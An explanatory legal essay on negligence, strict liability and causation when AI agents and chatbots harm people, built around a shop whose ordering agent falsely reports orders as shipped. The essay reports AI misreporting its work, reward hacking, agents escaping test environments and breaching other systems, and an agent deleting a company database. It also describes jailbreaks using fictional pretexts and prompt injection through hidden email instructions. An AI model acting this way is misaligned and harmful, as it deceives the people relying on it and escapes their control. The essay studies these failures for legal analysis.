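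The statute must also be intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect the kind of person who suffered it. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule that required pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule existed to stop the spread of disease. For the same reason, a law against algorithmic discrimination would do little to support a ventilator patient's claim.

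A breach of Article 26 would better support a claim for physical injury, because the AI Act expressly aims to protect health and safety. If a hospital ignored an instruction to have a nurse confirm every triage decision and a patient died while waiting, the instruction would show what the hospital should have known and done. An American or English court would not apply EU law, but might still accept the instruction as evidence of what careful hospitals do.

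### Which warnings count most

Outside these statutes, a claimant has to prove knowledge from whatever warnings existed. Their strength depends on whether they reached the deployer, how closely they matched the failure, and whether a business of that kind should have read them. For the shop, the probable order from strongest to weakest is:

| Source of notice | What it would show | How the shop might answer |
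|---|---|---|
| A clinic's report that a "shipped" order never arrived | The shop actually knew its own agent did this | It had no time to act before the injury |
| Instructions telling customers to check entries against courier receipts | The supplier warned its customers and named a precaution | The wording was too vague to act on |
| The agent's system card | Anyone who looked could have learned of this failure | The supplier never mentioned the card |
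| An industry list of vulnerabilities | People who secure such systems knew of the general problem | The list was written for engineers |
| An academic paper | Somebody had discovered the problem | No reasonable shop reads such papers |

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its well-known list of risks for applications built on language models. That list, like an academic paper, would count for much more against a company that sells AI agents than against the shop. How much a source counts can also depend on the quality of its warning. A line in the instructions saying that AI can make mistakes is less useful than a system card that describes false completion reports.

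Public statements by the heads of AI companies are a weaker kind of notice, but they are central to a lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they also argue the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

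On knowledge, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mainly alleges that the defendants know they have no reliable way to control their systems. In support, it quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites a stock market filing of 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

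Knowledge could matter a good deal to the nuisance argument. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. American courts generally allow claimants to use an opponent's own statements as evidence.

But "AI might end the world" is even broader than "AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly", and the only precaution it suggests is not building AI. Altman's remark also came seven years before ChatGPT. Investors can sue over risks they were not told about, so companies have reason to list every conceivable danger in a stock market filing. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing. Such statements would do little to help the ventilator patient, since the shop did not make them and they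 don't mention orders.

The complaint's account of recent incidents is more useful as evidence of what the companies knew. It alleges that after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, several companies investigated thousands of other cases in which their models had acted without human control. If that is right, the companies knew about a particular kind of failure in their own systems. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

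Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, relies on more direct warnings. According to Fortune (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated safety warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If Florida can prove that someone warned OpenAI about a specific danger before that danger harmed anyone, the warning would be much stronger evidence than any of Altman's statements about the end of the world.

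## Is it negligent to deploy a system with a known flaw?

Even if the ventilator patient proves that the shop knew about its agent's false reports, the patient must still prove breach. A bus company is not negligent merely because it runs buses knowing that they will eventually injure someone.

AI companies already seem to be fighting on this ground. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for lawsuits in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The search found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. (OpenAI's plea of "unforeseeable use" in the Raine case concerned what the user did, not how the model behaved.)

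### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable precautions comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of six barges in New York harbour, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, which tore a hole in its hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The barge owner's attendant had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

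Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* explains, Hand compared the burden of taking adequate precautions (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the seriousness of the resulting injury (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

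*B < P × L*

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and reduced its damages.

The shop handles 50,000 orders a year, and its agent falsely reports one in 2,000 as complete, which makes 25 failures. Most end in a refund, but one in 50 causes an injury costing $400,000. The expected loss from injuries is therefore 25 × 1/50 × $400,000, or $200,000 a year. Comparing the agent's entries with courier receipts every day would cost $20,000 a year and catch 90 per cent of the false ones in time. The shop is negligent if it does not make these checks, because they would prevent $180,000 of expected harm a year for $20,000. Their cost is compared with $180,000 rather than $200,000 because they would not prevent the remaining harm.

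Different numbers can reverse the result:

| Situation | Cost of the precaution per year | Harm it would prevent per year | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check against courier receipts | $20,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| The same check, with a better model that fails once in 50,000 orders | $20,000 | $7,200 | No |
| The same check at a shop selling mostly gloves, where one failure in 5,000 injures someone | $20,000 | $1,800 | No |
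| Telephoning every customer to confirm delivery, with no other check | $250,000 | $200,000 at most | No |
| Telephoning only about 2,000 orders for breathing equipment, which account for four-fifths of the injuries | $10,000 | $160,000 at most | Yes |
| A second check, on top of the daily one, to catch everything it misses | $50,000 | $20,000 at most | No |

If nothing else changes, the daily check is worth its cost as long as the agent fails more often than about once in 18,000 orders. A shop that buys a much better model may therefore be entitled to drop a check that it would have been careless to skip a year earlier. As with the telephone calls, a precaution can also be required for some orders even if it would be unreasonable to take it for every order.

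The formula is rarely this easy to apply in real cases. Hand conceded two years later that its quantities hardly permit numerical estimates, and American juries usually hear only the general instruction about a reasonably careful person. P is particularly hard to estimate for AI agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, which discusses how insurers might price the risk, the actuary Li points to thin audit trails and nondeterministic behaviour. A shop that keeps its logs and courier receipts can estimate P better than an insurer can, because it can count its own failures. If it discards those records, it has little ground to object if a jury accepts the patient's estimate.

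### Small risks that somebody knew about

English judges weigh much the same things, though they do not use the formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground in Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. The accident was foreseeable, since players had hit balls into the road about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords still found the club not negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person would have disregarded it.

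The shop's risk is far too high for it to compare itself to the cricket club, because it expects 25 false reports a year and one injury every two years. With the better model in the table, it would expect one false report a year and one injury every 50 years, and the comparison would be reasonable.

Even then, *Bolton* does not allow a defendant to ignore every small risk. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the case about the ships that burned in Sydney harbour, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person disregards a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineers had no reason to let oil pour into the harbour. The spill was illegal and wasted the owner's oil, and stopping it would have cost nothing. So if the shop's software has a free setting that holds ventilator orders until the courier scans the parcel, the shop should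 turn it on, however rarely the agent fails.

Lord Reid, who sat in both cases, differed from Hand on one point. In *Bolton* he said that if the risk was substantial, a court should not consider how difficult the precautions would be. If cricket could not be played on a ground without creating such a risk, he thought, "it should not be played there at all". A shop with a substantial risk that is expensive to fix might therefore be more likely to be found negligent by an English judge who followed Lord Reid closely than under Hand's formula.

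### When the whole trade does the same

The shop may answer that no other medical supplier compares its agent's entries with courier receipts. Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Radio stations had broadcast a forecast of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

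Custom still counts as evidence. If most suppliers ran the check, the patient could easily show that it was practical and affordable. If none did, the shop could argue that sensible people had considered it and found it unnecessary. That argument is stronger in an old trade than in a new one. In *Stokes*, the case about the factory worker and the mineral oil, the judge allowed employers to follow a general practice that had long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge showed it to be clearly bad. Nobody has run AI ordering agents long enough to have such a practice.

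### The precautions available

Narrowing an agent's permissions is often the best precaution because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. The shop could let the agent prepare an order but allow only a courier's scan to change its status to "shipped". *“Rogue” AI Agents*, by the law firm Hunton, warns that an agent with access to linked accounts and company systems can do damage that looks more like a cyberattack than a faulty product. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. According to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*, PocketOS recovered its data because its cloud provider had backups that the agent had not reached. Keeping a backup out of an agent's reach costs little, so a business that failed to do so would struggle to defend itself under either Hand's test or Lord Reid's.

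Human checks are less reliable than they seem. A worker who approves 200 entries a day will see a false one only about once every ten working days, and may soon stop reading them carefully. The check is more useful if the worker compares each entry with something the agent did not write and focuses on the orders that could hurt someone.

The shop can use monitoring to detect a change in the failure rate, though monitoring does not prevent the first failure. A supply shortage can double the number of false reports even if the model stays the same, as with the out-of-stock orders, so a shop that calculated in January that it did not need a check may need one in March.

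A warning is usually the cheapest precaution and the one businesses prefer. It can be enough if it reaches the person at risk, describes the danger clearly and gives them an easy way to avoid it. The shop could use its website to tell clinics to telephone if a ventilator part has not arrived by noon, and a clinic might reasonably be expected to do so. But that warning would not reach the patient, who never sees the website. A warning is also a poor substitute for a cheap repair, since some clinics will miss it and others will forget it.

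Sometimes the only adequate precaution is withdrawal. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. Ramakrishnan cites the case to show that selling something at all can be negligent. Withdrawal costs a deployer whatever it gains from the system. Suppose no check worked, and the agent saved the shop $150,000 a year compared with ordinary software that never made this mistake. Keeping the agent would be careless, because it would impose $200,000 of expected harm on patients for a gain of $150,000.

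The agent has to be compared with whatever would replace it, though. If the shop's clerks used to mislay one order in 1,000, going back to them would double the number of failures. Courts are also reluctant to require a shutdown when the danger is modest. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), heavy rain left a factory floor slippery with oil, and the employer put down what sawdust it had. A worker slipped on an untreated patch, and the House of Lords held that the employer did not have to close the factory.

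### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are a sum added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Knowledge of the flaw matters much more to punitive damages than to ordinary negligence. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have known of the flaw or approved the conduct, so a warehouse worker's knowledge of the false entries would not be enough.

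The leading example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a boy who was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after being hit from behind. Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and they knew a repair would be cheap, but they went ahead with the car anyway. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure. The US Supreme Court has since said that punitive awards should seldom reach ten times the compensation. English courts award punitive damages far less often, mainly against officials who abuse their power and defendants who expected to profit from a wrong even after paying compensation.

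A company that calculated that a $20,000 check would prevent $180,000 of harm, and skipped it anyway, would be in serious trouble. A company that skipped another check because it would cost more than it saved has acted sensibly and should not be punished, but it may still dread showing that calculation to a jury, because jurors tend to dislike companies that put a price on injuries. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls and warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk.

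### The failure that gets past the check

Now suppose the shop runs the daily check, which catches 90 per cent of the false entries, and reasonably decides against the second check. About once in 20 years, a false entry will still get through and injure a patient. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

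Under ordinary negligence, the shop owes this patient nothing. The law treats other accidents the same way, but the result is uncomfortable when the shop keeps the savings from the agent and a stranger bears the injury.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a broader objection in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that negligence concerns the precautions a defendant takes while doing something and does not cover the decision to do it. If a model does harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent, the court has no missing precaution to identify. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite that danger can itself be careless, and relies on *Lance* and on Lord Reid's remark about cricket.

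Ramakrishnan has the stronger doctrinal argument, but the reply covers only systems that do more harm than good. It doesn't help the patient if the agent's benefits outweigh its harms, which is the difficult case Hawthorne's question raises.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but would make negligence easier to prove. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, a claimant who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for either side. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction, such as conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages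 a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court let him win because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone was careless.

One reason to extend the rule to AI is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the people who know enough to testify have worked for the large AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that extending the rule has a drawback, because claimants who have to prove carelessness search a company's files, and what they find can embarrass the company into behaving better. But Ramakrishnan thinks it wrong to make an injured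 person with a good claim do that work for everyone else's benefit, and notes that claimants already have a reason to do it, because evidence of bad conduct tends to increase the award.

Ramakrishnan has developers in mind, but a court could apply the same reasoning to the shop. The reasoning would become less reliable as fewer shops skipped the daily check. If 50 of 100 shops like this one skipped it, those 50 would injure about 25 patients a year and the 50 careful shops would injure two or three. A jury that knew only that an injury had happened could infer carelessness and be right about 91 per cent of the time. If only five of the 100 shops skipped the check, they would cause 2.5 injuries a year and the other 95 would cause 4.75. The same inference would then be right only about 34 per cent of the time.

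Res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine from the barrel of flour case, fits poorly when a known failure can still happen despite good precautions. The more careful the trade is as a whole, the weaker an accident is as evidence that the shop where it happened was careless. The doctrine would help a patient whose shop had been careless and hidden it, but a shop that could produce its receipts and its record of daily checks would still win.

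### Strict liability for dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, strictly liable, as people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger already are. The idea gained support after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, argues that the rule would be fair because it would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes.

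Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI easily meets the common usage condition, because so few organisations have the computing power to train it, and expects the argument to be about the risk condition.

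The shop's best defence in a negligence case is that the failure persists despite every reasonable precaution. Under this test for strict liability, the patient has to prove that same fact as part of the claim.

The shop would probably escape strict liability, because order-processing agents are becoming ordinary office equipment and one injury in 20 years does not make them as dangerous as dynamite. If strict liability did apply, the shop would still run the daily check, since that would save it $180,000 in compensation, and would still refuse the second check. It would have to pay for the remaining injuries, at an average of $20,000 a year or 40 cents an order, and could add that to its prices.

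The rule would make a difference if the agent saved the shop only a little, say $15,000 a year after the cost of the check. Under strict liability the shop would get rid of it, because the remaining injuries would cost more than that. Under negligence the shop might keep it, since courts seldom examine whether an activity was worth doing. Economists call this the effect on activity levels, and it is the strongest economic argument for Weil's rule.

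Ramakrishnan has several objections:

- Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them, such as gun manufacturers. As powerful models spread, they may also come into common usage.
- It is hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Attacking a power grid surely is, but finding flaws in software is also how people repair it.
- Developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. A company that had to pay for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis might stop its model from discussing diagnoses, and many patients would be worse off.
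- Strict liability gives a company no reason to make a disaster smaller once the disaster is big enough to bankrupt it. Take a developer worth less than $1 trillion, choosing between a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. It loses everything either way. Under negligence, the safer choice might at least persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

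Weil would use subsidies to address the lost benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target them precisely enough, because a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking the particular answers that might get it sued. This objection is serious for a hospital's diagnostic tool but less persuasive for the shop's agent, because most of the agent's benefit goes to the shop and its customers.

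The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's plan for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. The plan would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks, which a developer would pay after a smaller accident that it could afford. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that some of this needs legislation, including the insurance requirement and a proposal to put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Weil also concedes that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones, and would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents would also reduce the risk of large ones.

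### Animals with known dangerous tendencies

The older rules on liability for animals fit the known-flaw problem more closely than the rules on dynamite do. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal, such as a pet tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does. For a domestic animal, strict liability applies only if the keeper knows that the animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. An owner who knows that their dog bites is therefore liable if it gets out and bites someone, even if they used a good fence and a strong lead.

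If courts applied this to AI, the shop would be liable for every false report from the day it learned of the problem, whether or not it ran the daily check. Under ordinary negligence, knowing about the problem is not enough to make the shop liable.

But false reports are not unusual for AI agents. The American rule covers only tendencies that are abnormal for the animal's category, and fabrication and reward hacking are normal for language models, as scratching is for cats. The rule would better suit an outlier, such as a model that leaves its sandbox ten times as often as its competitors. A court could avoid this difficulty by treating all AI agents as wild animals, like tigers, but that would make no sense for the many agents that only do low-risk tasks such as booking meetings.

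The English statute, the Animals Act 1971, comes closer because it also covers behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses at night, and they broke out of their field and ran into a car on a main road. Their keepers had not been careless, and most horses would bolt if frightened enough. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two. An agent that reports falsely mainly when it cannot fill an order is much like a horse that bolts mainly when something frightens it. However, the Act applies only to animals, so Parliament would have to pass a similar law for software.

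The rule would also be harsher for AI. When a dog bites, its owner learns that it may bite again, but a neighbour with a dog of the same breed learns very little about their own. Shops that use the same model in the same way can learn much more from each other's failures. If one of them publishes an account of a false report by its agent, the others have reason to know about the tendency before their own agents have shown it, and they would not get the old rule's famous free first bite.

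## Does misuse by a user or attacker excuse the deployer?

Some AI failures happen only when someone other than the deployer also does wrong. A jailbreak requires a user who wants to get past the safeguards, and a prompt injection requires an attacker who writes the hostile text. If somebody gets hurt, the deployer can point to a person who behaved worse than it did. Whether this helps the deployer's defence depends on the law of intervening acts.

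### When another person's wrong breaks the chain

A decorator working alone in an English house went out for two hours to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable for the loss, because the risk of thieves was what made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

The Third Restatement of Torts states the same idea in two sections. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct, including the claimant's own. Where an independent act also helped to cause the harm, section 34 applies the same limit as section 29, which is that the harm must result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A court therefore has to identify the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.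 If they include the risk that someone would do roughly what the user or attacker did, that act does not break the chain of causation.

The leading English case is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, ran away at night from a camp on an island in Poole Harbour while the three officers in charge were in bed. The boys took a yacht and ran it into another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the second yacht's owner, since boys escaping from an island were likely to steal a boat and handle it badly.

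Lord Reid added that the other person's act must have been "very likely to happen", not merely foreseeable. This condition may help deployers less than it appears to, because the officers did not need to know which boy would take which boat. Likewise, if one in 5,000 conversations with a shop's chatbot is an attempt to trick it, a shop with 50,000 conversations a year should expect about ten attempts, whoever makes them.

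California's jury instruction on criminal and deliberate acts (CACI No. 433) requires a defendant that blames a criminal to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act.

### Three ways to misuse the shop's software

Suppose a shop that sells ventilator parts has a chatbot instructed never to explain how to switch off a ventilator's alarm. A patient who is tired of the noise claims to be a service engineer and gets the explanation. The next night a tube comes loose, no alarm sounds, and the patient is injured. The patient was foolish and dishonest, but if the shop was careless to rely on an instruction that anyone could talk the chatbot into ignoring, it was careless because of the risk of tricks like this one.

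The shop would be in a better position if the patient had needed hours of expert work to break the model. UK AISI's tests showed that some models are much harder to break than others, and a shop that had chosen a well-defended one would have a good argument that it took reasonable care. It would not need to argue about intervening acts.

In a second version, a customer persuades the ordering agent to send another patient's part to a different address, then sells it. The patient who needed the part did nothing wrong. To prevent this kind of fraud, businesses check who is asking before they redirect a parcel, so a shop that let its agent skip the check could not easily blame the fraudster.

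In the third version, a stranger hides instructions in an email, and the agent reads them and sends the stranger the part. The agent's system card listed prompt injection as a risk, and the shop could have limited what an email can make the agent do. The stranger is a criminal unknown to the shop, but the decorator in *Stansbie* was held liable for a theft by someone equally unknown to him.

Suppose the same hidden text sends a courier to a remote farm, where robbers attack him for his van. The shop was careless because an outsider could divert parts from patients. Violent robbery is a different risk, so the courier's claim against the shop would probably fail, even though both crimes began with the same email.

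### *Raine v. OpenAI*

No American court has yet decided a claim of this kind against a chatbot company after a trial. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. Raine and Raine (2025), in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, bring seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

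The parents allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by December. In the following months, they say, it discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs, and offered to help him write a suicide note. They blame features such as its persistent memory and its tendency to agree with users, which they say OpenAI designed to make people emotionally dependent.

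According to his parents, Adam got around a safeguard with little effort. ChatGPT had already offered to help if his questions were for a story. When it later answered a question with crisis resources, he replied that he was building a character, and it gave him the information. Users had been posting fictional pretexts of this kind since ChatGPT's first weeks.

The allegations about monitoring could be even more damaging. Raine and Raine say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the number flagged rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph he sent, a few hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk. OpenAI could call that score an unpredictable error, but that defence would be harder to make for months of flagged messages from one user whose age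 ChatGPT's memory had recorded. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also point out that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The post acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations, a known failure mode. It came four months after Adam's death, so it does not by itself prove what the company knew while he was alive. In October 2025 his parents amended their claim to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm before he died.

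OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Carrier Management, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Adam had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It also pleaded that any harm resulted at least in part from his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Its terms of use require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

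The answer contains several defences that a court would treat separately. Adam's history is relevant to factual cause, and the 100 referrals to reasonable care. The plea of unforeseeable use is the only one about foreseeability, and it looks like the weakest. California's misuse defence requires OpenAI to prove that the use was too extraordinary to foresee, but OpenAI wrote rules against self-harm and evading safeguards, so it evidently foresaw both. The rules may still help it argue that Adam was partly at fault. They are less useful as a contract, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

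OpenAI has a better argument about duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, because they were not in the position of a hospital or doctor treating him. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot company has no greater duty than a church. The parents can answer that ChatGPT allegedly helped with a suicide, whereas the counsellors in *Nally* failed to prevent one.

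No court appears to have ruled on the plea. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits and paused them all until a single trial judge took charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen cases and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), which says the litigation could take years. Lawyers filed four more cases in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says these are likely to join the group. The families were still waiting at the beginning of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

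### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The lawsuit that came closest to testing these arguments ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to simulated characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court that October. Lawyers for the claimants in the ChatGPT cases call her case the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company.

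On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether anyone had been careless. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because Florida law imposes one on a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. She allowed product liability claims about the design of the app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

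In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation. The ruling on duty remains useful to claimants, but it comes from a single trial judge and binds no other court.

### Users who attack other people

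Two of the California cases concern the same long exchanges with ChatGPT, after which Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. One lawsuit is about her death and the other about his. In a procedural ruling on 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the second while the first went ahead, according to Daily Journal (2026). The mother's estate may have the easier claim, since she never used the system or agreed to any terms. But it must also address a more obvious intervening act, her son's crime.

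A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one of them, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and a survivor brought a second federal lawsuit in August, which Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, describes. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on a time and place with many potential victims and on his choice of gun, Fortune (2026) reports. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing. (Florida's attorney general is pursuing the company separately.)

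In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi had already said publicly that "OpenAI knew this would happen". Both claims about what OpenAI knew may be true, because a company can expect a type of event without knowing that a particular person is planning one.

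What OpenAI needed to know depends on what it should have done differently. PBS reports that Joshi wants ChatGPT to have had guardrails that would let someone know police might need to investigate. OpenAI could only have alerted police to this attack if the conversations revealed it. A claim that ChatGPT should have refused certain questions doesn't depend on knowing who was asking, but many of the questions may have looked harmless. Nearly all students who ask when the student union is busy have an ordinary reason, such as wanting lunch, and a refusal wouldn't help them. OpenAI's defence would be weaker if the suspicious questions came together in a single conversation.

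Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI knew much more about the user. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it did not discover until after the attack.

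Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting began suing OpenAI in April 2026. The first seven lawsuits called the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices", as CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports. British Columbia brought its own case in September. One widower alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the company twice rejected the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). He also alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction to avoid the safeguards. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for calling the police.

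*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses are. In early December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. It said it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person" (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the claimants had quoted the conversations selectively.

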